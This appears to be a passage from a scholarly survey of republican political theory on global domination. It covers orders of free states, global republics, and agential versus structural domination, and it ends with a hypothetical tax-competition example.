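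Pettit answers that governments care about their standing, so a powerful state that openly ignores the shared terms loses respect and, with it, some of its influence. He also notes that even authoritarian governments claim to speak for their people and to want a world of equally free peoples, so their critics can hold them to those words. This pressure works best on governments that want others to think well of them, and may do little against one that has decided it doesn't need their good opinion.

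More importantly, weak states can combine. Ten small countries that negotiate as a bloc are harder to pressure one at a time, and a large economy has to offer them something that all ten will accept. Pettit advises weaker states against relying on global bodies alone, because stronger states may have too much influence there. He also suggests that mineral-rich countries could agree on common environmental standards for mining companies, which would otherwise play them off against one another.

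But each member of such a group has a reason to break the agreement. If nine countries insist on clean mining, the tenth can attract the investment by being lax. The group therefore needs a way to enforce the agreement without dominating its members. It may also contain a strong state, so that a small country escapes a distant power only to depend on a neighbour. Combining does help weak states, and they have few other means of resisting domination, but how much it helps depends on how well they can prevent domination within the group.

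### States hollowed out from outside

Pettit's imbalance problem mostly concerns what one government can do to another. In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni (2016) argue that globalisation releases forms of unchecked power that allow non-state actors as well as other states to dominate states. When a state loses its freedom in this way, its citizens lose some of theirs. Laborde and Ronzoni conclude that states should have a central place in thinking about global justice, but they do not defend the current states system.

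Ronzoni shows how this can happen in two kinds of case. In the simpler one, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and may demand drastic reforms in return, which a government can refuse only by giving up the loan. The other concerns labour abuses in the supply chains of multinational companies. Ronzoni thinks these often wrong states as well as workers, although campaigners usually describe them as wrongs to workers. A company can press a poor country's government to keep labour standards low or overlook violations, or threaten to leave a country with better standards unless its government relaxes them. Often it doesn't need to make threats, because ministers foresee the danger and act accordingly. Governments that cut taxes to compete for investment are in a similar position.

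Ronzoni calls the result "post-democracy", a term borrowed from the political scientist Colin Crouch. A post-democratic country still holds elections, but its government worries more about looking responsible to investors than about representing voters. Its citizens may have every institution for voting and contestation that Pettit recommends and still control little of what matters. Some people would say this describes their country's politics apart from any foreign pressure, and Ronzoni grants that many have never had reason to trust their state to protect them.

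Her remedy is to strengthen states through demanding common rules rather than a retreat behind borders. She draws on the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that a country cannot combine democracy, national independence and fully globalised markets. He would limit globalisation to keep the other two, through a new version of the Bretton Woods system. Under the original system, after the Second World War, governments cooperated on money and trade but could restrict movements of capital. A country that imposes capital controls alone may frighten investors away, but if many countries do so under a common agreement, investors have fewer places to go. The agreement limits what each government may do while restoring a choice its voters had lost.

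Ronzoni calls the political form of this project a demoicracy, a union of peoples who govern together without becoming one people. They would do so only on what they need to protect their joint freedom. People would have to act together across borders to have more say at home, and she considers whether they could be willing to do it. She distinguishes solidarity from charity. In Roman law, people bound *in solidum* were each liable for the whole debt, and solidarity in her sense also involves a shared fate and joint action to change it. Workers on strike have this kind of solidarity because each needs the others to win.

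Her historical example is the republicans of nineteenth-century Europe. Exiles from different countries shared ideas and supported one another's uprisings because they thought no king would fall for good unless the system that supported all the kings fell too. Most wanted a republic in their own country rather than a European one. She also cites a 2017 survey that asked citizens of the European Union to choose a metaphor for it. More chose an apartment building than a common home, a courtyard or a sinking ship. In an apartment building, everyone has a home of their own, but the neighbours have to cooperate to repair the roof or fend off a greedy developer.

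The survey gives Ronzoni's view some encouragement, but it is weak evidence. Thinking of the Union as an apartment building does not commit a person to sharing its costs, and the people surveyed already lived with common institutions that most of the world lacks. Ronzoni herself is only cautiously hopeful. Her observation that nationalist parties already coordinate across Europe is stronger evidence, because it shows that people can combine loyalty to their own country with cooperation abroad. But these parties can often cooperate by jointly opposing a rule, which takes less trust than making and obeying one.

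### Who controls the protectors

Ronzoni acknowledges that the institutions she proposes must be strong enough to protect states without taking over their powers. An objection from legal scholarship is that Pettit's version underrates how far international institutions can themselves dominate. Pettit does name the World Bank, the IMF and the WTO in his 2016 article among the bodies that could dominate a free people, so the disagreement is about whether his safeguards would work.

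Within a state, Pettit wants the people to force officials to respect common standards by opposing them and, if necessary, dismissing them. But he says international organisations should look for common standards and restrict themselves to policies consistent with these. An organisation that restricts itself because its officials believe they ought to is in the position of a kind master. It is under control only if someone can make it comply. The obvious candidates are the governments that set it up, but they control it only together. In the WTO, for instance, members normally decide by consensus, so a single member that likes the judges' reading of a trade rule can stop the others from changing it. The objection from the last word, which Bellamy and Waldron raise against constitutional courts, therefore applies at least as strongly to international judges, because amending a treaty is usually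 harder than passing a law.

The case for an order of free states survives the objection, but it then depends on the design of each institution. Governments can keep control of a body that needs their renewed consent, gets its money from them each year and leaves enforcement to them. Such a body poses little threat to small states but also gives them little protection. To restrain large companies and powerful governments, a body would have to be able to act against the wishes of some of its members, and it would then need the checks that Pettit wants for states. His proposals do not show that a group of governments could supply these checks as well as an electorate can.

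### Peoples without a legitimate state

Another difficulty is that Pettit excludes unrepresentative states from full membership. He holds that every people has a claim not to be dominated from outside, however its state is organised, but that only representative states can make this claim on their own behalf. Gädeke finds two possible reasons for this restriction in Pettit's work. One is that citizens who do not control their state are only a number of individuals, not a people in the collective sense, so whoever dominates the state does not thereby dominate a people. The other is that protecting such states would do their inhabitants more harm than good.

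The first reason conflicts with what Pettit says elsewhere. His 2016 article defines a people as those whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to act, so every state has a people, even an oppressive one. Gädeke's account of how such a people can be dominated rests on Pettit's theory of group agency, which explains how individuals can form a group that reasons and acts as one. To dominate a group, she argues, is to dominate its members in their practice of reasoning together, as distinct from dominating each of them in their private lives. This can happen even where the state does not represent the people, because they still have what she calls constitutive power, the power to found and remake their political order.

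Suppose that a foreign power controls the government of a small dictatorship. It did not install the dictator, and it even makes him close his worst prisons. The people had no control over their government before, but they could have overthrown the dictator and written a democratic constitution together. The foreign power can now prevent such a constitution from taking effect, so the people have lost something even though the worst prisons have closed.

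Against the second reason, Gädeke argues that gains in individual freedom cannot make up for the domination of a people. Weighing one against the other treats domination as a series of separate acts whose good and bad effects can be added up, when it is a continuing relation of power. Republicans should find this argument hard to resist, since they reject the same calculation when someone uses it to defend a kind master. She concludes that the international order must recognise every state as a member, and denies that this means ignoring what governments do to their own people.

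Pettit's constraints on intervention meet part of the objection. A group of states that acts under established standards, aiming to restore a country's institutions and then leave, is much less like a master than a single power that stays. But the country's people would still have no control over the group, and nobody would have to ask them whether the restoration was complete. Gädeke is right that their state's failings do not cancel their claim to be asked.

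Her conclusion raises a problem, because membership in most global bodies gives a government a share in making rules for others as well as protection. The people of the dictatorship have an interest in their state not being at the mercy of foreign powers, but neither they nor journalists elsewhere have an obvious interest in the dictator voting on those journalists' rights. An order of free states could protect every state from outside domination and still reserve some votes for governments that their citizens control. Somebody would then have to decide which governments qualify, and the excluded ones would have good reason to ask who controls that decision.

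## The case for democratic institutions across and above states

An order of free states, even if it worked perfectly, would let people influence global decisions only through their governments. Some republicans think this leaves too much power unchecked. The American philosopher James Bohman wants citizens to act politically across borders in many overlapping publics, without a world government. Others, including the legal philosopher José Luis Martí, want a global republic.

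### Democracy across borders

Bohman's *Democracy across Borders* (2007) starts from how much people now depend on decisions made outside their state. Some governments have responded by tightening their borders and concentrating authority at home, which does little about problems that begin abroad. Others have delegated authority to agents beyond the state, such as expert agencies. But an agent that knows more than the governments it serves can end up setting terms for them, leaving their citizens further from the people who decide.

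For example, a commission of engineers from two countries might decide how much water a dam releases each spring. The dam is in one country, and the farmers who need the water live in the other. The farmers can vote at home, but the river is only one of many issues in their elections, and they cannot vote in the country upstream. They can complain if the commission breaks its own schedule, but they have no way to make it consider a different one.

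Bohman thinks people in this position need at least the power to initiate deliberation, which means putting a question on the agenda and getting an answer from those who hold power. This "democratic minimum" falls short of the traditional ideal of popular sovereignty, in which a people writes all the laws it lives under. But it gives people more power than Pettit's editorial control, because they could raise subjects that a global body had never discussed, such as the debts of poor countries.

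Farmers who can initiate deliberation could also use this power to ask for other powers, such as seats on the commission, while farmers who can only complain have to take its membership and purpose as given. According to a Carnegie Council review of his book, Bohman defines democracy as the arrangements that let people, as free equals, set and revise the rules of their shared life, including the rules of democracy itself.

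Bohman also criticises the idea that democracy needs a single people with a fixed membership, a *demos*. Such a people can dominate outsiders even when it controls its own government well. If ministers manage the river exactly as the voters upstream want, the farmers downstream live under those voters' power. Foreign workers who spend decades in a country without a vote are in a similar position, because the citizens decide who may become a citizen. Merging the two countries would give the farmers a vote, but the merged people could still dominate its own neighbours.

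A single global people would have no neighbours, but Bohman rejects this solution too. He wants to show that democracy can extend across borders without concentrating power in a way that makes domination more likely. His alternative is a set of overlapping peoples, or *demoi*, each with some control over the institutions that affect it. In *From Self-Legislation to Self-Determination*, he writes that people have to divide their political capacities among several memberships. The farmers would remain citizens of their state and also belong to a public of everyone who lives along the river. In Ronzoni's demoicracy, by contrast, the peoples who govern together each have a state of their own.

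Bohman's proposal deals with the problem of agendas better than any arrangement in which only governments can make proposals. But the commission could listen to the farmers, explain its reasons and leave the schedule unchanged, and a much stronger country upstream could ignore the commission. Overlapping publics can also reach conflicting decisions. The river's inhabitants might want more water for fish, while the parliament upstream wants more electricity. A system that spreads power so widely has no obvious body to settle which decision stands.

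### From strong neighbours to a global state

The problem of the strong neighbour leads some republicans to propose a global state. In *Republican International Relations*, Wood (2015) argues that anyone who takes freedom as non-domination seriously must work towards one. He uses Pettit's earlier, interest-tracking account of arbitrary power and holds that the assurance of a penalty is what forces the powerful to track other people's interests.

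His main example is a small republic next to a country with far more soldiers, money and influence. The neighbour may never have threatened the republic, but if nothing would penalise it for interfering, its restraint depends on its own will, and the republic is in the position of a slave with a kind master. According to Wood, the same is true wherever some states are stronger than others and no authority above them enforces limits. Citizens of the weaker states are then unfree, however well they control their own governments.

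Wood takes two ways of ending such a relation from Pettit's 1997 book. The parties can become strong enough to defend themselves (reciprocal power), or both can come under an authority that protects them (constitutional provision).

Wood thinks reciprocal power fails to prevent domination between states. The Scottish republican Andrew Fletcher imagined forts in mountain passes, which could protect a country but not invade another. But countries would still have some tanks and aircraft, and a government with secure forts could send these abroad without worrying about its own defence. Research on protecting computer networks also helps people attack them. Forts also offer no protection against an embargo, or against a company that plays poor countries off against one another. Making states truly equal would require breaking up the large ones, and doing so against the will of their peoples would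 dominate those peoples.

Wood then considers the league of states that Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which members could join and leave freely and which could not coerce them. He supposes that every state belongs to this league and sincerely lives up to republican principles. No state then abuses another, but nothing compels them to behave well, so the weak are safe only as long as the strong keep their principles. Wood grants that a league would help, since a state that misbehaved would lose prestige.

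Wood concludes that only a global state can prevent domination among states, but he wants its powers to be very limited. It would guarantee all states the same sovereign liberties, enforce these with some kind of police force, and raise taxes to keep any state from becoming poor enough for others to exploit. It would leave domestic government to its members. States and their citizens could contest its decisions through courts, protests, the press and watchdog officials, but the decisions would not need democratic approval in advance. Wood suggests that NATO members could begin by pooling their forces, and that small neighbouring countries would then join to gain a say in the union's decisions. He admits that superpowers might refuse to join, and that domination might increase for a while because small countries outside the union would face a larger neighbour than before.

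Republicans who accept that even a kind master dominates his slave can hardly deny that unequal power between states can amount to domination. The argument from there to a global state is weaker. Wood treats any league that can coerce its members as a confederate state, but states can punish one another under common rules without a common police force. The WTO, for example, can authorise one member to impose trade sanctions on another that has broken its rules.

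Such arrangements depend on promises. If nine small states agree to defend one another against a tenth that could defeat any five of them but not six, a threatened state is safe only if at least five others keep their word. Wood would probably object that the threatened state has exchanged dependence on one state for dependence on several, as he says of countries that receive aid from a group of donors. But a global state would also depend on soldiers, judges and member governments keeping their promises. They might be more reliable under a global state, but the difference is one of degree.

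It is also unclear what would control the global state. Wood answers that the people under it must keep it in check by contesting its decisions. But if courts, protests and a free press can control the strongest power on earth, they might also control a strong state in a league. Wood can reply that a global state, unlike a foreign power, would have procedures for hearing the weak. These procedures would help only if someone could make the state obey its own courts. Because Wood requires only that people can contest decisions, they would have no assured way to make the global state take up a subject it preferred to ignore. To meet Pettit's later standard of equally shared control, it would probably need elected institutions as well.

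Martí defended a decentralised global republic in "A Global Republic to Prevent Global Domination" (2010). In *Política y bien común global*, Martí (2012) gives a reason for global institutions that does not depend on fear of strong neighbours. He uses Waldron's idea of the "circumstances of politics", in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Martí argues that the whole world is now in these circumstances, because global common goods call for joint decisions and conflict over them is inevitable. A stable climate is one such good. His argument gives good reason to think that someone has to make global decisions, but states could make many of them through separate treaties or agencies, without a single republic. Núñez Donald (2023), in *Republicanismos deliberativos y democracia más allá del Estado*, compares Martí with Bohman and the legal scholar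 Samantha Besson, who all look to deliberative democracy to make global bodies more democratic.

### Objections to a world state

Pettit rejects a world state mainly because he thinks it could not come about, but many republicans think it would be undesirable even if it could. In *L'idea di stato globale nella filosofia politica democratico-repubblicana*, Miglino (2023) answers several of their arguments. The state he has in mind is federal, with a constitution, a parliament, and courts and a government that have some power to coerce. Its laws override local laws that conflict with them, its parts can secede only with its approval, and everyone on earth is a citizen with some loyalty to it.

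Kant feared that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. A federation is not a monarchy, and Wood answers the fear of domination by pointing to the early United States, whose states pooled some efforts and otherwise governed themselves. But he concedes that the states later lost some of that autonomy.

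Much depends on who controls the armed forces. Miglino allows local forces alongside global ones. If the largest members' armies could defeat the global force, those members could resist a global despot, but they could also defy a ruling in favour of a weak neighbour, and Wood's original problem would return. Wood would have members hand over command of their forces, which would prevent this defiance but leave nobody able to stop a despot. The global force could instead be stronger than any one member but weaker than several together. It would then protect a weak state from a single aggressor, although not from an alliance of strong ones. Kant's fear therefore counts heavily against a global state that monopolises force, but much less against one with this balance.

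Despotism would be worse in a global state because nobody could leave it. The political theorist Rainer Bauböck and others value the possibility of leaving a state because it gives governments a reason to listen to their citizens and lets exiles organise resistance from safety. Miglino replies that the right to leave protects people less than it seems to, since few people can give up their homes, jobs and friends, and authoritarian governments often close their borders. He adds that to force such a government to let people go, other states would need authorisation from an impartial global authority, which would look very much like a global state. People can try to escape illegally, but this is dangerous, and in a global state they could take similar risks by rebelling.

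Miglino is right about the costs of leaving, but a safeguard that few people use can still protect many others. His argument about force also overlooks the most common kind of help, which is taking in refugees. A country can do this without coercing the government they fled. The republican exiles of the nineteenth century mainly needed somewhere to live, meet and publish, and rebels inside a global state would have no such place. Even in a federation, people could move from a badly governed member to a better one but could not escape the global authority. A global state would therefore remove a real safeguard, and the loss would matter more as the state's powers grew.

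Critics also argue that citizens of a very large state have too little influence to stay vigilant. A parliament of 800 members for 8 billion people would have one member for every 10 million, compared with roughly one for every 100,000 in the British House of Commons. Citizens in such a state could hardly meet one another, so they would depend on leaders who speak through the mass media, and they might lose interest in politics altogether.

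Miglino answers that citizens of national democracies already take part mostly through representatives and the media, so anyone who rejects a global democracy because its citizens would rarely take part directly should accept only villages and small towns as democratic. Communities of that size are too weak to decide independently on much that affects their members. Larger communities contain more groups, which makes it harder for any of them to form a permanent majority. Research on municipalities and very small states suggests that voters there pay more attention to candidates' personal qualities and to favours than voters in larger places do. A federal world state could also leave local matters to local governments.

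These replies refute the view that smaller communities are always more democratic. The point about majorities also matters for minorities like the twenty, since no country has as much as a fifth of the world's population, but groups of countries could form lasting majorities. If seats followed population, the rich countries might lose every vote on global taxes, which would give them a strong reason to stay out. Studies of towns and microstates are also a poor guide to a state with nearly six times India's population. The size objection does not prove that a global democracy is impossible, but citizens would find it much harder to control than any existing government.

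Some writers also argue that a global people is inconceivable because a people can recognise itself only in contrast to outsiders. Miglino rejects the analogy with individuals behind this argument. A person may need others to recognise who she is, but the members of a group can work out its identity among themselves. Politics does not need foreigners to mark its limits either, because liberal states already separate public matters from private ones.

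Miglino takes more seriously the argument that a global people could exist but does not. Bellamy and others hold that democracy needs a public with a shared civic culture, which depends on things such as a common public sphere, past and language. Some of them add that creating these for the whole world would flatten cultural differences worth keeping. Miglino does not decide whether this argument succeeds, but he claims that it commits republicans to a world divided by cultural identity, as nationalists recommend. He concludes that republicans must either admit that they are close to nationalism or take the global state more seriously.

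This choice is too stark. Citizens of one state need to follow the same debates and know whom to blame for a decision, but they don't need a common ancestry or culture to do so, and Indian and Swiss citizens do it in several languages. A republican can therefore doubt that a global public exists without thinking that every cultural nation should have a state. That doubt is reasonable today, but it would become less so if such a public developed. It is also a weaker objection to Wood's small global state than to one that decided on schools and pensions, since people who share little else can agree that no country should invade another.

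### Between free states and a global republic

Some republicans want more than an order of free states but do not call for a global state. Lovett (2016), in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, takes the present system of states as given and asks what people owe to foreigners. He finds that most republicans think citizens must keep one another equal enough to control their common state, but owe foreigners only enough help to set up a free state of their own.

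Lovett thinks this overlooks a direct link between poverty and domination. People who cannot otherwise meet their basic needs may put themselves under someone's arbitrary power, for example by taking a sweatshop job or working illegally in a rich country. When Lovett wrote, some 300 million people in India lived on less than $1.25 a day, although India had a reasonably well-functioning democracy. On the view he criticises, wealthy countries should direct their aid elsewhere, because poverty has not prevented India from being a free state. Lovett concludes that the strength of a duty to protect someone from domination should depend on her vulnerability, not her citizenship. He also finds a republican reason for more open borders, since workers in poor countries would be harder to exploit if they could move.

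This seriously challenges the programme of free states, because the domination it describes can continue after a people has built the institutions Pettit recommends. Defenders of free states can answer that a government free from outside pressure could protect its own workers, and Lovett agrees that stronger states would help. But such a government may be too poor to do so. People who escape an employer through foreign aid then come to depend on the donors, a difficulty Lovett does not discuss. Wood argues that a body in which the recipients have a say must guarantee the aid, because even a group of donors can all withdraw. If he is right, Lovett's duties require some of the global institutions that Lovett sets aside.

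Meine (2022), in *Free states for free citizens!?*, looks for a middle way in institutional design. She thinks that defenders of free states tie citizenship too closely to the state, while cosmopolitans neglect democratic self-government's need for boundaries. She therefore proposes a "republicanism of plural polities", in which states are only one of several forms of political community, existing at different levels. Under this scheme the farmers might be full citizens of a river authority with its own elected council, as well as of their state. The authority would have a definite membership, so everyone would know who could vote for the council. But any boundary leaves some people outside it, and the fishing villages on the coast, which also depend on the river, might have no say in the council's decisions.

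Republicans who share one ideal of freedom recommend very different institutions. Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, traces this to three requirements of that ideal. Institutions should avoid excessive concentrations of power, bring informal inequalities of power under institutional control, and encourage citizens to be active and vigilant. At the global level these requirements are in tension, and Ronzoni thinks they do not determine whether the world should keep its states, adopt a cosmopolitan order or try something else.

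A global state could restrain rich countries and large companies, but only by concentrating power far from most citizens. An order of free states keeps power dispersed and closer to citizens, but it can control a large company only if governments build strong common institutions. Bohman's overlapping publics would spread power and give citizens an active part in using it, but they would be the least able to make a powerful state or company comply.

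Ronzoni sees a modest case for gradual change, because nobody knows how radically new global institutions would work, and people can reverse a small step that turns out badly. This favours proposals that are easier to undo. Two countries that let people on both sides of a border raise questions before a river commission can withdraw that right later, but countries that hand their armies to a global authority may be unable to get them back.

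## Domination by agents and domination by structures

In arguments about free states and global republics, the dominator is usually an agent, such as a strong neighbour, a bank or an international agency. But governments also change their laws under pressures that nobody seems to control, for example when investors move their money to wherever taxes are lowest. On the agential view, only an identifiable person, group or institution can dominate, while on the structural view, rules, markets and social positions can too, even where no single agent intends or controls the result. The choice between these views affects what contestation can achieve, because a government can sue a bank or oppose an agency's decision but has nowhere to take a complaint against a market.

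### Why Pettit and Lovett require an agent

Pettit and Lovett both take the agential view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes Lovett's formula that "to be dominated is to have a master". The master must be something that acts on beliefs and purposes. One reason is that a claim of domination is a complaint against other people. A drought can ruin a farmer more thoroughly than a landlord could, but it makes no sense for her to resent the drought or demand that it answer to her. If domination did not require an agent, it would be hard to explain why droughts and diseases do not dominate people.

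Pettit accepts in *On the People's Terms* that husbands and employers usually have dominating power because of the way law, culture and the economy are organised. He thinks these structures make domination possible, but the husbands and employers do the dominating. The philosopher Rafeeq Hasan calls this the facilitation view. On this view, a treaty that lets creditors seize a government's assets would not itself dominate the government, but it may put the government in its creditors' power.

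The agential view also has an overgeneralisation problem. Keith Dowding pointed out that for any person there is some coalition of others who could stop her from doing what she wants. If that were enough for domination, nobody could escape it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers by separating two kinds of possibility. An existing agent may be able to interfere with her, in which case that agent already has power over her. Or an agent with this power may one day exist, in which case she has reason to worry to the extent that this is likely, but she is not yet under anyone's power.

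On Pettit's account, a group of people is one agent if they share a goal and a plan, and each plays a part if and only if the others can be expected to play theirs. His examples are a local council, which makes plans as problems arise, and a team of lifesavers, who follow plans prepared for particular emergencies. To dominate, an agent must also know about its power. Lovett adds "latent teams", whose members have not yet acted together but are ready to. A homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant faces a latent team, because any diner who wants him out can expect the staff and the other diners to help.

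Six countries that surround a small one could strangle its trade by all closing their borders. On Pettit's account, they do not dominate it if they distrust one another and have never considered doing this, but they do if they have a standing agreement to close their borders together, even if they never act on it.

### What the mugger lacks

Gädeke, who defends every people's claim not to be dominated from outside, thinks the agential view misplaces the source of domination. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) starts from a mugger who points a gun at you in a park. Pettit counts this as domination because you are at the mugger's mercy. But if the capacity to interfere is enough, the mugger seems to dominate everyone in the park he could shoot, including people who have not noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is aiming at, domination depends on what he does, and republicans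 lose the feature that distinguishes it from interference. Pettit also requires that the mugger know of his power, which excludes visitors he has not seen, but the dilemma remains for those he has seen.

Gädeke's solution is that power is domination only if social norms and practices sustain it by systematically empowering some people and disempowering others. Suppose that in one country people regard mugging women as normal and the police ignore it. A man who robs women there has robust power that does not depend on darkness or on nobody passing by. He dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, because he would go to prison for robbing a man. In a country that protects everyone, a mugger's power is opportunistic and disappears when somebody stops him. He restricts his victim's choices but does not dominate her.

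On this account domination always involves more than two parties. Gädeke borrows the term "peripheral agents" for those who dominate no one themselves but sustain the dominator's power, such as the police officers who ignore the robberies. She also describes a "systemic" domination that needs no particular dominator. A woman in the sexist country may live and work only with women, so that no man is in a position to interfere with her. The country's norms still determine how others see her and how much weight they give her words, and she has no say in those norms. Pettit would say that she is at risk of domination, whereas Gädeke thinks she is already dominated.

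Cécile Laborde drew a related distinction in 2010. As Gädeke reports, agent-relative domination rests entirely on someone's personal resources, such as strength or a gun, while systemic domination rests on institutions. Laborde counts both as domination, so an ordinary mugger can dominate his victim. Her concept of systemic domination is also narrower than Gädeke's, because it is still one person's power over another.

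In a note to his 2026 paper, Pettit still maintains that a person with little general power can dominate someone when an opportunity arises. Although it is certainly odd to deny that a man with a gun to his head is in another's power, Gädeke's account better explains what institutions can achieve. No legal system can make robbery impossible, but it can ensure that robbers get no support and that their victims keep their standing as equals. A theory that counts every successful robbery as domination makes this look like failure. Gädeke's account also distinguishes a white man robbing a black woman in a racist society from a black woman robbing a white man there.

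Pirates who seize a small country's ship, like an ordinary mugger, lack robust power over their victims, since most navies will hunt them. A great power that stops the country's ships whenever it likes, while other governments look away, does have robust power, and those governments are its peripheral agents. Gädeke assumes that nobody can acquire robust power over others unless third parties at least tolerate it. She sets aside the possibility of a being so powerful that it would not need such support.

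### Power without a holder

Other writers find domination even where nobody is in anyone's power. Labour republicans in nineteenth-century America argued that because a few people owned the land and the tools, a worker could not produce anything without finding a boss. A worker still looking for a job is not yet in any employer's power, but she is unfree because she cannot make a living without submitting to one. Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. A government that will have to borrow next year from one of ten banks is in a similar position, although none of the banks has power over it today.

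Pettit could reply that the worker and the government face only the possibility of domination. That reply is adequate for remote dangers, but the worker is almost certain to have a master, though she does not know which one.

Iris Marion Young gave the structural view much of its vocabulary. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she defined domination as institutional conditions that keep people from taking part in determining their actions or the conditions of their actions. This definition does not mention a dominating agent. *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes a single mother, Sandy, who has to move because a developer is converting her building. Rents near her work are too high, so she buys a car to live further out, but then cannot pay the three months' rent that a landlord wants in advance. She faces homelessness, although the developer, the landlord and her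 employer have each behaved normally and within the law.

Young calls this structural injustice, which exists when social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation. She thinks that everyone who contributes to such processes through ordinary actions shares a responsibility to change them, but is not guilty in the way a thief is. A defender of the agential view can accept nearly all of this. Young's later definition treats domination as something that unjust structures expose people to, which is close to saying that they facilitate it. The disagreement is sharper over her 1990 definition, which treats the lack of a say as domination whoever or whatever causes it.

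Mark Rigstad uses the structural view to criticise Pettit's law of peoples. He argues that Pettit treats peoples as more separate than they are and expects too much of self-sufficient states as protectors of their citizens. He also objects that Pettit recognises domination only where identifiable agents impose it, intentionally or through negligence. He thinks the result is nearly as inegalitarian as Rawls's scheme. Amy Allen's chapter *Domination in global politics* (2015) also criticises Pettit's model as applied globally.

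Rigstad's second charge is a little unfair, since Pettit wants weak states to combine and wants international law to protect them. Gädeke supplies a correction to the third. For Pettit, interference has to be intentional or something like it, but an agent can have the power to interfere without intending to have it. A husband whom the law puts in charge of his wife dominates her even if he wishes the law were different. But Pettit's account still requires an agent who holds the power, and in global politics there often seems to be no such agent.

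### A race that nobody ordered

Taxes on companies make a good test. Suppose two neighbouring states, North and South, both tax company profits at 25 per cent because voters in each elected a party that promised that rate. Companies make 100 billion a year in profits in each state, so each government collects 25 billion. Capital can move freely, and 10 billion in profits moves to the state with the lower rate for every percentage point of difference between the two. These figures are hypothetical, and real companies move less readily.

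North's finance minister cuts its tax rate on profits to 20 per cent to close a deficit. As a result, 50 billion in profits moves there from South, raising North's revenue to 30 billion and halving South's. South then cuts its rate to 15 per cent, North goes lower, and so on.

| | North's rate | South's rate | North's revenue (billions) | South's revenue (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
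| North cuts | 20% | 25% | 30.0 | 12.5 |
| South cuts | 20% | 15% | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| North cuts again | 12.5% | 15% | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| Where the cuts end | 10% | 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The cuts stop at 10 per cent because a state that went down to 9 would attract another 10 billion in profits but collect only 9.9 billion, slightly less than before. Neither state can return to 25 per cent alone, because all its taxable profits would leave. Although every minister made a sensible decision, each electorate has lost the policy it voted for and 15 billion a year in revenue.

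Dietsch and Rixen argue in *Justice and International Tax Competition* that international tax competition undermines states' ability to determine their own fiscal policy and increases inequality of income and wealth within and between countries. Ronzoni, in *Global Tax Governance*, considers it the clearest sign that states can no longer set their fiscal policy in full isolation when capital is highly mobile. Risse and Meyer, reviewing Peter Dietsch's *Catching Capital* (2015), agree with him that the interactions between tax systems have dynamics of their own.

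The agential view has trouble treating the investors as the dominators. They are not a team in Pettit's sense, because they have no common goal and each would move its money whether or not the others did. None of them can change a tax rate alone, and few know or care that they have helped to do so. A more promising answer is that the two states dominate each other, since each knows that it can empty the other's tax base whenever it likes and nobody can stop it. Andreas Schmidt has argued that domination can be mutual in this way, as between two gunslingers who are equally fast on the draw. The agential view therefore handles this case better than its critics suggest. But this answer requires that cutting one's own tax rate count as interference with a neighbour, and Pettit's unfinished list of sovereign liberties does not settle whether it does.

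This answer also stops working as the number of states grows. If fifty states of equal size compete, a tax cut by one takes only a little from each of the others, and no state can ruin another, but rates still fall. On the agential view, the voters of all fifty states have then suffered a misfortune, like farmers in a drought. Their governments may have been unwise to let capital move so freely, but nobody dominates them.

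By Young's 1990 definition, by contrast, the voters are dominated, because they cannot take part in determining the conditions under which their governments act, and institutions rather than nature have brought this about. The main structural reply to the charge of treating misfortunes like bad weather as tyranny is that people make the rules on the movement of capital and on where a company owes tax, and could change them. The philosopher William Clare Roberts finds a similar idea in Marx, that market forces constrain a producer's judgement much as a master would, since anyone who ignores them goes out of business.

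Gädeke does not discuss taxes in the mugger paper, but her account would probably draw finer distinctions here. A system of rules does not dominate people merely by constraining them. She points out that language constrains its speakers without setting some of them above others. North and South lose equally, so neither is the other's inferior. But the rules favour people whose wealth can cross a border over people whose jobs and homes cannot, and the second group pays for the missing 15 billion. If there is domination, it is between these two groups, not between the two states.

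Now suppose that the other companies stay and that one large firm makes 40 of the 100 billion in profits in North. It tells the finance minister that it will leave for a third country unless North cuts its general rate from 25 to 20 per cent. If she refuses, North will collect 25 per cent of 60 billion, which is 15 billion. If she agrees, it will collect 20 billion. The firm could have demanded any rate above 15 per cent, and she would still have done better to agree.

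The views largely agree about a firm that could threaten to leave a country. The firm is an agent, and Pettit counts a credible threat as a form of interference. On his account, the firm dominates the government even if it says nothing, provided that its directors know what they could do. Gädeke could say that the firm's power is robust, since laws protect its right to move and other governments are eager to receive it. Ronzoni extends Pettit's point to tax competition. The extension is sound where a government fears a particular company, but it is doubtful where the government fears thousands of small investors, because none of them is holding back a threat.

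Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that agents can have structural power, against the intuition that power works only through what agents intentionally do. Brian Barry thought that people who get what they want without intervening may simply be lucky. Whether the silent firm is lucky or powerful depends on what would happen if it wanted something else. If North cut its rate because of the other investors, the firm merely benefited, and could not have stopped the cut had it preferred high taxes and good roads. If the minister studied the firm's annual report and would have raised the rate had its directors asked for better roads, the firm has power, even if it never contacts her.

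### Finding someone to appeal to

The two cases differ most in what the voters of North can do next. Against the firm, they can demand that its directors defend the threat in public, and parliament can require a long period of notice or tax companies that leave. These measures may all fail, but the voters have somebody to oppose. In the race between states, they can protest to their own government, which will truthfully reply that it cannot afford 25 per cent, or to South's government, which is accountable to other voters. The encyclopedia's article on domination points out that people can contest a market from within only by offering something better or cheaper, which reinforces the market. In the same way, a state that responds to low taxes with lower ones reinforces the race.

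People who cannot appeal to anyone within a structure have reason to want an institution that governs it. Gädeke allows that institutions beyond the state may become necessary where states cannot remedy domination, especially when it reaches individuals across borders. Suppose the fifty states create a tax authority that can set a minimum rate by a two-thirds vote. Thirty-four of them, all rich, set the minimum at 25 per cent. The other sixteen are poor and had used a rate of 15 per cent to attract factories despite bad roads and few skilled workers. The market had already made high rates unaffordable for every state, and the majority has now also forbidden low rates to states that had good reason to choose them.

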